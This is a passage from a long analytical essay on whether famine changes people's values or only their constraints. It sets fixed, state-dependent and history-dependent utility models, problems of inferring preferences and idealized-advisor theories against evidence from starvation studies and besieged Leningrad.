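Some men also secretly bought or stole food, although they had promised to keep to the diet. Keys dismissed two for breaking it and made the men take a companion whenever they left the laboratory. Most kept to the diet, but it is hard to know how many would have done so unwatched. At least some men seem to have stayed committed to helping the starving while losing much of their warmth towards the people around them.

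Unlike people in a famine, these men had doctors, a date when the hunger would end, and no children to feed. Each had his own ration, so nobody would starve because another man ate. Keys compared the men before, during and after starvation, but he had no well-fed control group living under the same conditions, so boredom and confinement may explain some of the changes.

Researchers could not ethically starve volunteers like this today, let alone make them compete for food. They could in principle take Bartoš's games to a place where famine had already begun. But researchers with money to hand out would have a duty to feed the players first, so they would be studying people who had just received help.

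## Can values be modelled as functions of circumstances?

Even if someone ran Bartoš's games during a famine, the results might not show whether a starving man who kept all the money had stopped caring about other people. Writing the rival explanations for his choice as formulas shows where their predictions differ.

Let x be an outcome, such as who eats how much and who survives. Let s be a person's circumstances, including the food supply, danger, the law and what other people do, and let h be all the circumstances he has lived through so far. A function u gives each outcome a number, and he prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Someone who shares in good years and hoards in bad ones could fit any of three models:

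- Fixed values, u(x). He always ranks outcomes in the same way, but his circumstances limit which outcomes he can bring about and what they cost him.
- State-dependent values, u(x, s). The ranking itself is different in a famine, and it goes back to what it was when the circumstances do.
- History-dependent values, u(x, h). What he has lived through alters the ranking, so his old values need not return when the food does.

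In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defended a very strong version of the view that values are fixed. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everybody and will still be there next year. In their view, an economist who explains new behaviour by a change in taste has given up too early and should look for a change in prices or incomes.

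Stigler and Becker count as prices many things that people don't pay for with money. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music come to want more of it, and Stigler and Becker attribute this to a fall in price rather than a change in taste. They argue that people value musical appreciation, which comes from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than before, and the effective price of appreciation falls. Heroin raises the effective price of euphoria, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. A user who is determined to have his euphoria therefore takes more and more heroin while getting less euphoria from it.

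This method could also explain a famine survivor who still refuses to share food in good years. Suppose he has always valued his neighbours' company and trust, and used to get them by sharing meals. If the famine killed his friends and left his surviving neighbours suspicious of him, sharing meals now brings him less company and trust, though he values them as much as before. So even a permanent change in behaviour doesn't show that values depend on history.

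Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their thesis directly, and they defend it by how much it explains. That is a good reason to look for hidden prices first, but a weaker one for believing that tastes never change. The Minnesota volunteers lost their sense of humour as they starved, which is hard to explain by a change in prices.

### A worked example

Suppose a person has y units of food and a neighbour has none. Each of them needs m = 2 units to live. If there is enough for both, the person chooses a gift g to make this sum as large as possible:

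ln(y − g − m) + w · ln(g − m)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra mouthful matters most to whoever is closest to starving. The weight w is how much the person cares about the neighbour's food compared with his own, and in this example it is 0.5. At the best gift, handing over a little more would help the neighbour, at half weight, exactly as much as it hurts the giver. This gives

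g = (m + w(y − m)) / (1 + w)

With 12 units of food, he gives 4.67, or 39% of it. With 5 units, he gives 2.33, or 47%. The gift halves but the share rises, because the neighbour needs two units to stay alive however little food there is.

With 3 units, both of them can't live, and the formula no longer applies. We have to put a number on a death. Suppose each death counts as −20, with the neighbour's again at half weight. Keeping everything then scores −10, and giving everything away scores −20. A smaller gift would leave the giver hungrier without saving anybody, so he gives nothing. (A mother who cared twice as much about her child as about herself would give the child all of it.)

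If the neighbour also had 12 units, it would be best to give him nothing. So with one unchanged value, the person gives nothing while the neighbour has a harvest, a good deal when that harvest fails, a larger share of his own food as it runs short, and finally nothing again. Sharing rises and collapses in roughly this order in the anthropologists' model of famine.

But a loss of concern would also explain why the person stops giving. If w fell to zero when he was down to 3 units of food, he would give nothing then either. The table shows what would happen if his food later returned to 12 units.

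| Gift when the person has | 12 units | 5 units | 3 units | 12 units again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed values: w is always 0.5 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 4.67 |
| State-dependent values: w is 0 only at 3 units | 4.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 4.67 |
| History-dependent values: w falls to 0 at 3 units and stays there | 4.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the gifts could never tell whether the values behind them were fixed or state-dependent. This identification problem arises because the same behaviour fits both changed values and unchanged values under changed constraints.

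Observers would learn more from the case with 5 units, where the person can save the neighbour and live. If w had already fallen to zero, he would give nothing instead of 2.33. A partial loss of concern would be hard to detect, though, because nearly all of the gift goes to keeping the neighbour alive. If w fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the gift would shrink only from 2.33 to 2.17. That is still 43% of his food, a larger share than the 39% he gives in the good year, when w is 0.5.

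It is also easy to infer a change in values that hasn't happened. A model that leaves out the minimum people need to live gives the best share as w/(1 + w). Under that model, a rise in gifts from 39% to 47% would mean that w had risen from 0.64 to 0.88, which would wrongly suggest that hunger makes people kinder.

### Tests that could separate the models

When nobody can spare food, we could test whether people still help in ways that require no sacrifice. Anyone with a w above zero should help, while someone with a w of zero has no reason to.

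Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, came close to this with rich and poor households in a Dutch city. They put 360 envelopes through the wrong doors, each visibly containing a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson. Half also held a banknote, and the other half held a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use, so the finder gained nothing by keeping it. Poor households sent on 27.8% of the envelopes with cash and 47.8% of those with cards, while rich households sent on 76.7% and 85.6%.

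The temptation of the cash seems to account for 20 percentage points among the poor, but a large gap remains where there was nothing to steal. Posting a letter still takes about three minutes, and poor households returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, about eight percentage points fewer for each week. When the researchers offered some households €20 to post a letter, only 60% of the poor ones did. Since many poor households didn't post a letter even for €20, their failure to post one for a stranger's grandson is weak evidence that they care less about strangers.

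The researchers have interpreted the experiment in two ways. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, that rich and poor had the same social preferences once the analysis allowed for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to the poor. The 2021 version still finds a gap of 31 percentage points for the worthless envelopes after controlling for factors such as time since payday, and leaves its cause open. So even in a randomized experiment where helping took little effort, the researchers' conclusions about values depended on how they modelled need.

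In a famine, the equivalent might be telling a neighbour where officials are handing out grain, though this could reduce a person's own share if the grain is likely to run out. Passing on the news shows only that he cares a little, since even a tiny w would be enough to make him do it.

Guilt is another possible sign that a man still cares about his neighbour, but it is hard to interpret. A man who cares should feel terrible about letting his neighbour die, yet he may feel grief without guilt if, like the man in the example, he did the best he could by his own values. A man who has stopped caring, with a w of zero, shouldn't feel terrible, but he may feel guilty because he has broken a rule he grew up with. Guilt can also come late, as it did for some Leningraders. They may have been too exhausted to feel what they valued, or they may have regained their old values and then judged what they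 had done without them.

We could also ask a hungry woman what other people should do. If only her constraints have changed, we would expect her to tell a neighbour with 12 units to give about as much as she would have given if she had 12. If she now cares less about people in general, we would expect her to recommend less. But hungry people have an interest in telling the well fed to share. Advising others also requires no sacrifice from her, so she may just repeat the norm. Or she may have stopped caring about her own neighbours while still thinking that others should care about theirs.

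Asking the same person about the same case at different times, such as what someone with 3 units of food should do, avoids some of this. If her values are fixed, she should give the same answer in a good year, during the famine and after it. If they depend on her circumstances, only her answer during the famine should differ. But a well-fed person may not know what starving is like, so her answer may change during the famine because she has learned something. After the famine, she may want to excuse what she did.

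In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) mention an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which most participants endorsed standard rules of rational choice. Participants whose own choices had broken a rule often changed those choices to fit it. A survivor who says he was wrong to hoard may likewise be correcting a mistake, or he may be applying values he did not have at the time.

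Some changes in people's moral judgments are also just noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI on such judgments, warns that answers from a single session may not be stable, and that only repeated questions show whether and how they change. To study a famine, researchers would have to ask each person at least twice in plenty and twice in hunger. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether answers differed more between a good year and a famine than from one week to the next.

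The last test is whether people return to their old behaviour when food comes back. A full return can count against history-dependent values, but fixed and state-dependent values both predict it, so the surveys in which people's priorities rebounded aren't evidence for one over the other. A failure to return is also ambiguous, as with the survivor whose friends had died.

Several tests together can be more persuasive than any one alone. Suppose a woman keeps her last 3 units, tells her neighbour where to find relief, says at the time that richer families ought to share, and gives again after the harvest. Someone could still insist that she had stopped caring, but they would need separate explanations for her advice, her stated view and her later giving.

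### Inferring values from behaviour

All these tests depend on assumptions about how people turn their values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much these assumptions matter. It models a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour with whatever good sense or bias the person has. An observer who could predict everything the person does would know only the combined result, p(R).

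"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A man who lets his neighbour starve may care about him and reason correctly that there isn't enough food for both. He may not care, or he may care but overestimate how much food he needs because hunger has made him panic. His actions don't even rule out that he hates himself and keeps the food by mistake. If we reverse all of a person's values and assume he always chooses what he likes least, we predict the same behaviour as if he had his original values and always chose what he liked most.

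Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simplicity won't rule out such explanations, even though they sound much too contrived to take seriously. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to act as he does, or that he wants whatever he does. They also argue, though they don't prove, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than these.

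They also don't think we can solve the problem by asking people. What people say about their own values varies with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. We therefore have reason to treat guilt, advice and hindsight with caution, but not to ignore them.

This conclusion is less gloomy than it may seem. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, they assume that people are roughly sensible about getting what they want, and that people who don't cry at a death aren't very sad. But we learned to rely on these assumptions in ordinary life, and they may fail in the cases this report considers. A starving man may not be roughly sensible, and some Brazilian mothers held back their tears for the sake of the dead child.

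Observing people in many different situations helps with some versions of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the environments differ enough, what we learn from someone's choices in them can guide good decisions in a new one, even when the choices don't fully reveal the rewards. But this works only if the same rewards lie behind the choices in every environment, so we can't use it to find out whether famine changes what people value.

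Letting values depend on circumstances also makes it harder to find out what people believe. Suppose a farmer stores a lot of grain. He may think that famine has a one in ten chance and would make grain ten times as valuable to him, or that it has a one in five chance and would make grain five times as valuable. He stores the same amount either way, since 0.1 × 10 equals 0.2 × 5. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the general result. We can credit a person with any beliefs that treat every state as possible, and then rescale his values in each state so that all his choices stay the same.

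### Is a function of circumstances just a more general fixed value?

A simple way to turn state-dependent values into fixed ones is to include the circumstances in the outcome, so that keeping one's grain in a famine and keeping it in a good year count as two different outcomes. Then u(x, s) is a single, unchanging function of a longer description. If we include history in the same way, nobody's values ever change in this sense.

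The trick leaves almost no content in the claim that values are fixed. In the worked example, a constant w of 0.5 implies a particular gift at every level of food, and one different gift would refute it. If w can differ at every level, almost any pattern of gifts will fit. The claim can therefore be tested only if its defenders decide beforehand what may go into the description of an outcome. Stigler and Becker's theory faces this objection whenever they explain behaviour by a stock of skill or "capital" that nobody has measured.

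Nora Ammann (2023) defends the opposite view, that human values are malleable, in *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never thought about, so they can't already have an attitude to each one. Famine is such a situation for anyone who has always had enough to eat.

Ammann recognizes that not every change in conduct is a change in values. A person who obeys a gunman has not adopted new values, and a starving man could likewise say that hunger changed his conduct but not his values. Ammann counts a change in values as genuine only if it is substantial, shows in how the person reasons and acts, and could have gone another way. If the change was bound to happen, it may only have been the unfolding of a value the person already had.

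That second requirement gives an odd result for famine. Suppose that anyone who loses a quarter of their body weight stops caring about strangers, then starts caring again when they recover. The change would be inevitable, so by this standard it might not count as a change in values. It would be part of a fixed pattern that all humans share, which is what u(x, s) describes. Yet starving people would still be indifferent to a stranger who asked them for bread, and a researcher who asked them about strangers at the time would find the same indifference.

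Ammann also considers the objection that only shallow values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he learns that it is empty, but he still likes chocolate. In the worked example, the gift is the yellow box and concern for the neighbour is the chocolate. The objection is right about many cases, but we can't assume that some deeper value always stays the same. If w itself has fallen, the only deeper value may be a very general wish to live well, which would be compatible with almost any conduct.

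Whether the difference matters depends on what we want to know. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes this point about a woman buying insurance. If we only want to predict which policies she will buy, we can safely assume that her values are the same in every state, because the rival models make identical predictions. The assumption matters if we want to know what she really believes. Similarly, a relief agency that wants to predict how much food villagers will share this month can use either model.

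A person's choices during a famine show how he ranks the options he has then. They don't show how he ranks sharing in a famine against hoarding in a good year, because he never has to choose between those. Even choices that make famine more or less likely don't fully settle that comparison. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), we can add a bonus to everything a person does in one state and subtract a matching amount from whatever leads into that state, without changing which behaviour is best. More data of the same kind won't remove this ambiguity.

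A person's plans may be more revealing. Suppose a farmer in a good year expects a famine. If he has one fixed function that already takes famine into account, he should endorse whatever he is going to do in it and have no wish to stop himself. If he expects to stop caring about his neighbours and hates the idea, he may put grain into a village store that he can't open alone. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev recall the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people can behave as if they had two selves, one of which wants clean lungs. A farmer who locks up his grain treats his hungry self as a smoker treats the self that wants a cigarette. (He might also join the store just to make sure that his neighbours contribute, so this test isn't perfect either.)

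Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also ask who decides what counts as context. They define a context property as one that influences a choice but isn't relevant to which option is better. In their example, a diner picks a cake partly because the restaurant has put it at the front of the buffet, though he would not call its position a reason to choose it. He might disagree with an economist about whether other properties are relevant, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see no reason to automatically accept the economist's judgment.

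Hunger may be only partly like the position of the cake. It is obviously relevant in one way, since a hungry man has a better reason to keep his bread than a man who has just eaten. But hunger can also make him hate the sight of a beggar, and he might not regard that hatred as a reason for anything. A model that puts all the effects of hunger into s, or all of them into x, treats these two effects alike.

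Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prefer to let a person's different selves confront one another, with the person aware of what influences each of them. They reject always deferring to the person's judgment of the moment, and they also reject deferring to an outside expert who imagines what he would choose if he were enlightened. Their approach would suit someone who has been both fed and hungry and can remember both. It is harder to see how it would work for someone who has never gone hungry or who starved to death.

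Some AI researchers face a practical version of this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers often treat people's present values as a fixed target, although abrupt environmental changes can alter them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent longer-term commitments. If a system learned what villagers wanted from their choices in a famine, it could badly mispredict what they would want the next year under any of the three models. If values are fixed, the system would need to know how much food there was. If they are state-dependent, it would also need to have seen the villagers in a good year. If they are history-dependent, even what it had learned in earlier good years might be out of date.

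### When context changes the weights

Circumstances could also affect a decision by changing the weight given to each of several fixed values. The nearest formal work is about combining moral theories, or many people's preferences, into one decision.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that the group's choice between two options must not depend on what people think of other options. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, relax the conditions so that some information about those other options can count. One of their examples is the well-being of a single individual over time, which suggests we could treat a person's fed and hungry selves a little like two voters.

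*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) studies an agent that is unsure which moral theory to follow. Each theory scores the available actions, and the agent weights each theory by how much support it has. The weights then change with the context, because some theories are less reliable in some situations. An agent that is short of time or information can't predict consequences well, so it should rely less on theories that require such predictions. In a situation that nobody foresaw, it should rely less on rules, as when an ambulance has to enter a park where vehicles are banned.

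People in a famine are exhausted and don't know when help will come, which favours keeping to simple rules. But those rules may have been made for ordinary years, which is a reason to depart from them. So this approach doesn't tell us in general whether someone in a famine should become more or less attached to the rules.

Szabo and Modgil's main example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or one unconscious patient, and it weighs two moral theories to decide. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism does the same unless a rule applies, and here it includes a rule about saving the patient but none about the insulin. The robot has too little computing power to calculate consequences reliably, but the rule is still reliable, so the robot gives more weight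 to the rule-based judgment about the patient.

| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Act utilitarianism: adjusted weight | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: adjusted weight | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer to save the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the final decision does too. Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups can reverse when the groups are combined. In their example, admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied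 to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison doesn't help them much. At Berkeley, the figures for each department are the better guide to whether the departments treated women unfairly, so by analogy we should trust the verdict the theories agree on. The robot reverses that verdict only because it uses different weights for the two rooms. If it used 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, the insulin would win 2.2 to 1.2, and if it used 0.13 and 0.87 for both, the insulin would win 3.61 to 2.61.

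Szabo and Modgil have good reason to distrust the agreement between the theories, since both rank the insulin higher because of the same shaky prediction that the blockade will last. But the robot should respond by revising the prediction. If the blockade may soon end, the insulin is worth less. Once its score under the two-level theory drops below 3, that theory ranks the patient higher, and the theories no longer agree.

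A starving household that doubts a basket of grain would save its neighbours can similarly lower either its estimate of what the gift would achieve or the weight it gives to their lives. It may keep the grain in either case, but it has come to care less about its neighbours only in the second.

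## How do theories of idealized values treat the conditions a person lives in?

A household that stops caring about its neighbours during a famine, and starts again afterwards, has held two attitudes to them. Philosophers who define true values by idealization need a way to choose between the two, and most of them would start by improving something in the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists what different philosophers require before a person's motives can settle what he has reason to do. Michael Smith requires full information, or at least no relevant false beliefs. Bernard Williams requires faultless deliberation from the motives the person already has, and John McDowell requires ideal virtue. Richard Brandt requires desires that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. None of these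 philosophers requires that the person be fed or safe, so a starving man who could still think clearly could meet most of these requirements.

The philosopher Roderick Firth (not the anthropologist who visited Tikopia) imagined a moral judge who is not in any particular situation. In 1952 he proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is consistent, and he has no interests of his own and no feelings for particular people. In other respects he is a normal human being.

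Firth's ideal observer judges an act together with its circumstances, so he can approve of hiding grain in a famine and condemn it in a good year. But Firth also requires the observer to be "normal", and someone who grew up in a famine and someone who never missed a meal may both be normal yet feel differently when they picture the same dying neighbour. Brandt similarly objected that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently because of their upbringing. Firth needed every ideal observer to agree, but full knowledge may not lead people to agree if what they have lived through permanently alters their values.

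### Rawls on fear, scarcity and liberty

John Rawls paid more attention to circumstances in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from "considered judgements", which people make in conditions where they are least likely to go wrong. He leaves out judgements made when people are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He then looks for principles that fit the remaining judgements, and revises the principles or the judgements where they conflict.

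A rule that excludes the judgements of people who are upset, frightened or have something to gain would have disqualified almost everyone in besieged Leningrad. Nina Kobyzeva, who wrote that nobody could have helped a person freezing in the street, was probably upset and had an interest in finding an excuse. The rule would also exclude an official with a good ration card, who stood to gain from the view that he owed her nothing. It leaves people who are calm and have nothing at stake, few of whom have ever starved. Fear is a good reason to doubt someone's judgement, but frightened people often know something about the situation that calm people don't.

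To find principles of justice, Rawls imagines people choosing rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it or how rich it is. They do know that goods there are only moderately scarce, as in Hume's middle range, so they don't choose rules for a city with too little bread to keep everyone alive.

Even within that range, they would rank basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, above economic gains only if conditions were reasonably favourable. In a poorer society, they would accept limits on liberty if that were the only way to reach a point where everyone could enjoy it. Rawls argues that once people have met their most urgent wants, more wealth matters less to them compared with liberty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that rational people need not rank the two this way, and that Rawls was relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen. Rawls later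 allowed that a rule guaranteeing basic needs could come before the one protecting liberty.

This resembles the fixed-values model, in which a person's ranking stays the same but the best choice under it depends on how much food he has. A hungry man who would trade his vote for bread need not be making a mistake, and he may care about voting as much as anyone.

Rawls's account of a person's good is harder to apply to a famine, because he defines that good by the plan of life that would be most rational for the person given reasonably favourable circumstances. For a starving woman, that may be a plan to train as a teacher, which doesn't help her decide whether to share the last of her grain.

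### Copying an ideal self or taking its advice

A starving man who wants to know what to do might imagine himself well fed, fully informed and perfectly rational. This idealized self would give a bowl of porridge to a hungry neighbour, because he wouldn't need it, and would eat a large dinner. Either act could kill the starving man, since he may need the porridge to survive and a large meal after long starvation can be fatal.

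In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) calls the approach in which people copy an ideal self the exemplar model. Its defenders could reply that a starving man's ideal self should be starving too, with only his knowledge and reasoning improved. That ideal self might keep the porridge and eat it slowly. But copying him would still be a mistake wherever the real man's ignorance or weakness affects what the real man should do.

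crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of an online article on these theories, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She ought to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to. Similarly, a starving man ought to ask where officials are handing out grain, and his fully informed self wouldn't bother.

Tubert illustrates the problem of weakness with a case that Smith adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson. A squash player has lost so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her racquet into her opponent's face. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. If the real player tried that, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down. Leningraders who ate their family's bread on the way home had a similar problem. A perfectly rational person could carry the loaf home alone without eating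 it, but a real person might do better to take her sister along.

In 1978, the philosopher Robert Shope named the mistake behind such cases the conditional fallacy. People commit it when they define something by what would happen under a certain condition and overlook that the condition would change the thing they are defining. The starving man needs information, but if we imagine him fully informed, he no longer needs it. Similarly, if we imagine him well fed, he no longer needs food.

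Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the fallacy by asking the ideal self for advice. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his situation, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. He then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

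In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick, and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. Taking all this into account, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. They are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus's wish doesn't make them good, since he has that wish only because of those facts.

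When A is starving, A+ takes his hunger and the empty store as given. A+ would recommend small meals and a walk to the relief post, even though A+ needs neither. Railton ties what is good for A to the facts at the time, so it can change after the harvest even if A+'s principles stay the same. Railton also doesn't expect one set of norms to suit every society.

Railton's definition covers only what is good for A. Whether A owes his neighbour some porridge is a moral question, which Railton answers by giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

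Smith applies the advisor model to all reasons for action. Overton (1996) quotes him as saying there is "an analytic connection" between what is desirable and what a fully rational person would desire, one that follows from the concepts themselves. Unlike Railton, Smith also argues that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. If he is right, the ideal versions of a starving Leningrader and a comfortable American would give the same advice to a woman carrying bread home. Smith accepts that if the ideal versions wouldn't agree, there are no reasons of the kind he is trying to describe.

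### Which of a hungry person's desires should the advisor accept?

Hunger changes what people want, so an advisor has to decide which of their desires to treat as part of their circumstances. Tubert would have the advisor accept desires that don't rest on other desires, such as a craving for pickles, and correct those that depend on reasoning. In Williams's example of the second kind, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, but it contains petrol.

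Tubert's rule works well for a farmer who hides his grain because he wrongly believes his neighbours are planning to rob him. It works less well for the Leningraders who hated people ruined by hunger. If starvation produced that hatred directly, without a mistaken belief, an advisor following the rule has to accept the hatred as one of their circumstances. He could still plan around it, as he would with the squash player's rage. But then he needs a reason to resist this hatred when he would indulge a craving for pickles, since neither rests on a mistake.

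*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) raises a more general problem about the desires of the advisor, A+, for the person advised, A. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. A+ and A also have different goals, so A+ must adjust what he wants for himself to suit A's circumstances, and Railton doesn't explain how. We can't solve this by telling A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting A's good, which is what we are trying to define.

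Suppose A+ admires generosity so much that he advises the starving man to give his porridge away. A+ may understand something that the man is too hungry to see, or he may have failed to adjust his own ideals to someone who is about to die. Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own present desires, and compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures. He recommends caution about claims to know a person's interests.

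### Can a secure advisor understand hunger?

Railton's A+ needs vivid knowledge of what it is like to starve, which facts about calories won't supply. Even if the Minnesota volunteers had read everything about hunger before their experiment, they would still have learned something from going hungry.

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could have this kind of knowledge about every life open to them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example that someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Hunger raises a similar problem. A person who has always been secure may be unable to imagine a winter that hardly anyone expects to survive, and a survivor of such a winter can't learn what sitting down to dinner is like for someone who has never been through one.

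Sobel considered whether it would help for the advisor to live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember all of them at the end. According to crazy88, Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane. The first objection seems especially serious for starvation. If hunger weakens people's concern for others, a safe and well-fed advisor may remember that he once felt indifferent to a dying neighbour and still be unable to see the neighbour that way.

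Sobel also worried that an advisor used to a perfect life might think his ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury. An advisor who had known security could easily think this about a starving man who very much wants to live.

Another objection, which crazy88 calls "too many voices", bears on the choice of background conditions. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible ideal selves. A woman idealized from the summer of 1941 might give different advice from the same woman idealized from January 1942. Railton suggests that we could work out what A+ wants by adding one piece of knowledge at a time, if the order in which people learn things makes no difference in the end. He calls this "a big 'if'", and the assumption is even less likely to hold if experiences such as starvation permanently alter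 what people care about.

Rosati doubts that people would have to listen to such an advisor. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to fully understand how this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy, she may not be moved by what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Similarly, a man whose hunger has made him indifferent to strangers may not care what a kinder version of himself would want.

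Rosati also argues that no single advisor could appreciate every kind of life. A life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of ignoring them each seem right only to a certain kind of person. To fully appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He also suggests requiring the advisor to know only what the person herself can know. If a woman can't grasp starvation while she is fed, her fed and starving selves would probably have different advisors. Rosati refers to what people care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", when they have the available information and are free of emotional distress. Few people in Leningrad met those conditions in the winter of 1941–42. Anyone who adopts them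 as a standard has already decided to trust people's calmer selves.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by treating people's ideals as part of their motivations. A starving woman may feel nothing for her neighbours but still want to be someone who cares about them, which gives her some reason to listen to a kinder advisor. But this answer doesn't work for someone who has lost both the feeling and the ideal.

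crazy88 prefers to simulate many versions of a person, from different starting times and with different histories, and let them vote and bargain in a parliament. No version has to experience every life, so none needs amnesia. But the parliament would have to include both fed and starving versions, and somebody must decide how many seats each group gets. The article warns that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane. For someone in a besieged city, giving a seat to every month of his life would produce a very different parliament from giving seats only to the months when he had enough to eat.

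### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's answer

Even if a perfect advisor were possible, we would need a reason to prefer his desires to the ones people actually have. David Enoch asked for one in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He points out that it makes sense to replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time, and the watch is more likely to show it with a new battery. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Philosophers who think a person's desires determine what is good for him seem to lack this kind of reason for idealizing. They can't say that idealizing makes the desires more accurate, because they believe there is nothing for the desires to be accurate about.

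Rawls sets aside judgments people make when frightened because they are likely to be mistaken, which makes sense if there is a correct answer to miss. If there is a correct answer about what a starving man owes his neighbour, we should choose the background conditions in which people are best at finding it. Those conditions may not be comfortable, since hunger and comfort could each blind people to different duties. If there is no correct answer, we need some other argument for saying that hunger impairs judgment. And if we rely on actual desires instead of idealized ones, a man's values during a famine will be whatever he wants at the time, including things he wants by mistake.

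Enoch accepts that his objection doesn't defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. They could choose the conditions that make the revised idea most useful, but they would have to defend that choice.

Sobel, who had attacked full-information theories in 1994, answers Enoch that people can be right or wrong about what their options would be like. For example, a woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that she wants a marriage that doesn't exist, and doesn't truly want the one she would have. Full information gives people an accurate idea of each option, so that their desires respond to what it would actually be like.

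He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can do this without deciding beforehand which flavour the person should prefer.

In Sobel's comparison, the testers keep the taster's hunger constant, but Sobel doesn't say how hungry the taster should be. If people like rich flavours when they are starving and light ones when they are full, a test with starving tasters and a test with full ones are both fair, but they have different winners. A fed man and a starving man could likewise understand exactly what it would be like to give away the porridge, and still want different things. Sobel gives a good reason to correct their mistakes about the porridge and about each other, but no reason to prefer either man's desires once those mistakes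 are gone.

Enoch defended his objection in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how differently idealization can work in these theories. In the case of famine, idealization could mean informing someone about hunger or relieving him of it, and Sobel's argument supports only the first.

### Who chooses the procedure?

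The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once considered idealization his best guess about what makes things valuable, but came to doubt that it can provide a single authoritative standard. He considers three ways to choose an idealization procedure. We could look for one that is best whatever the person thinks, use the one the person actually favours, or use the one they would favour after being idealized.

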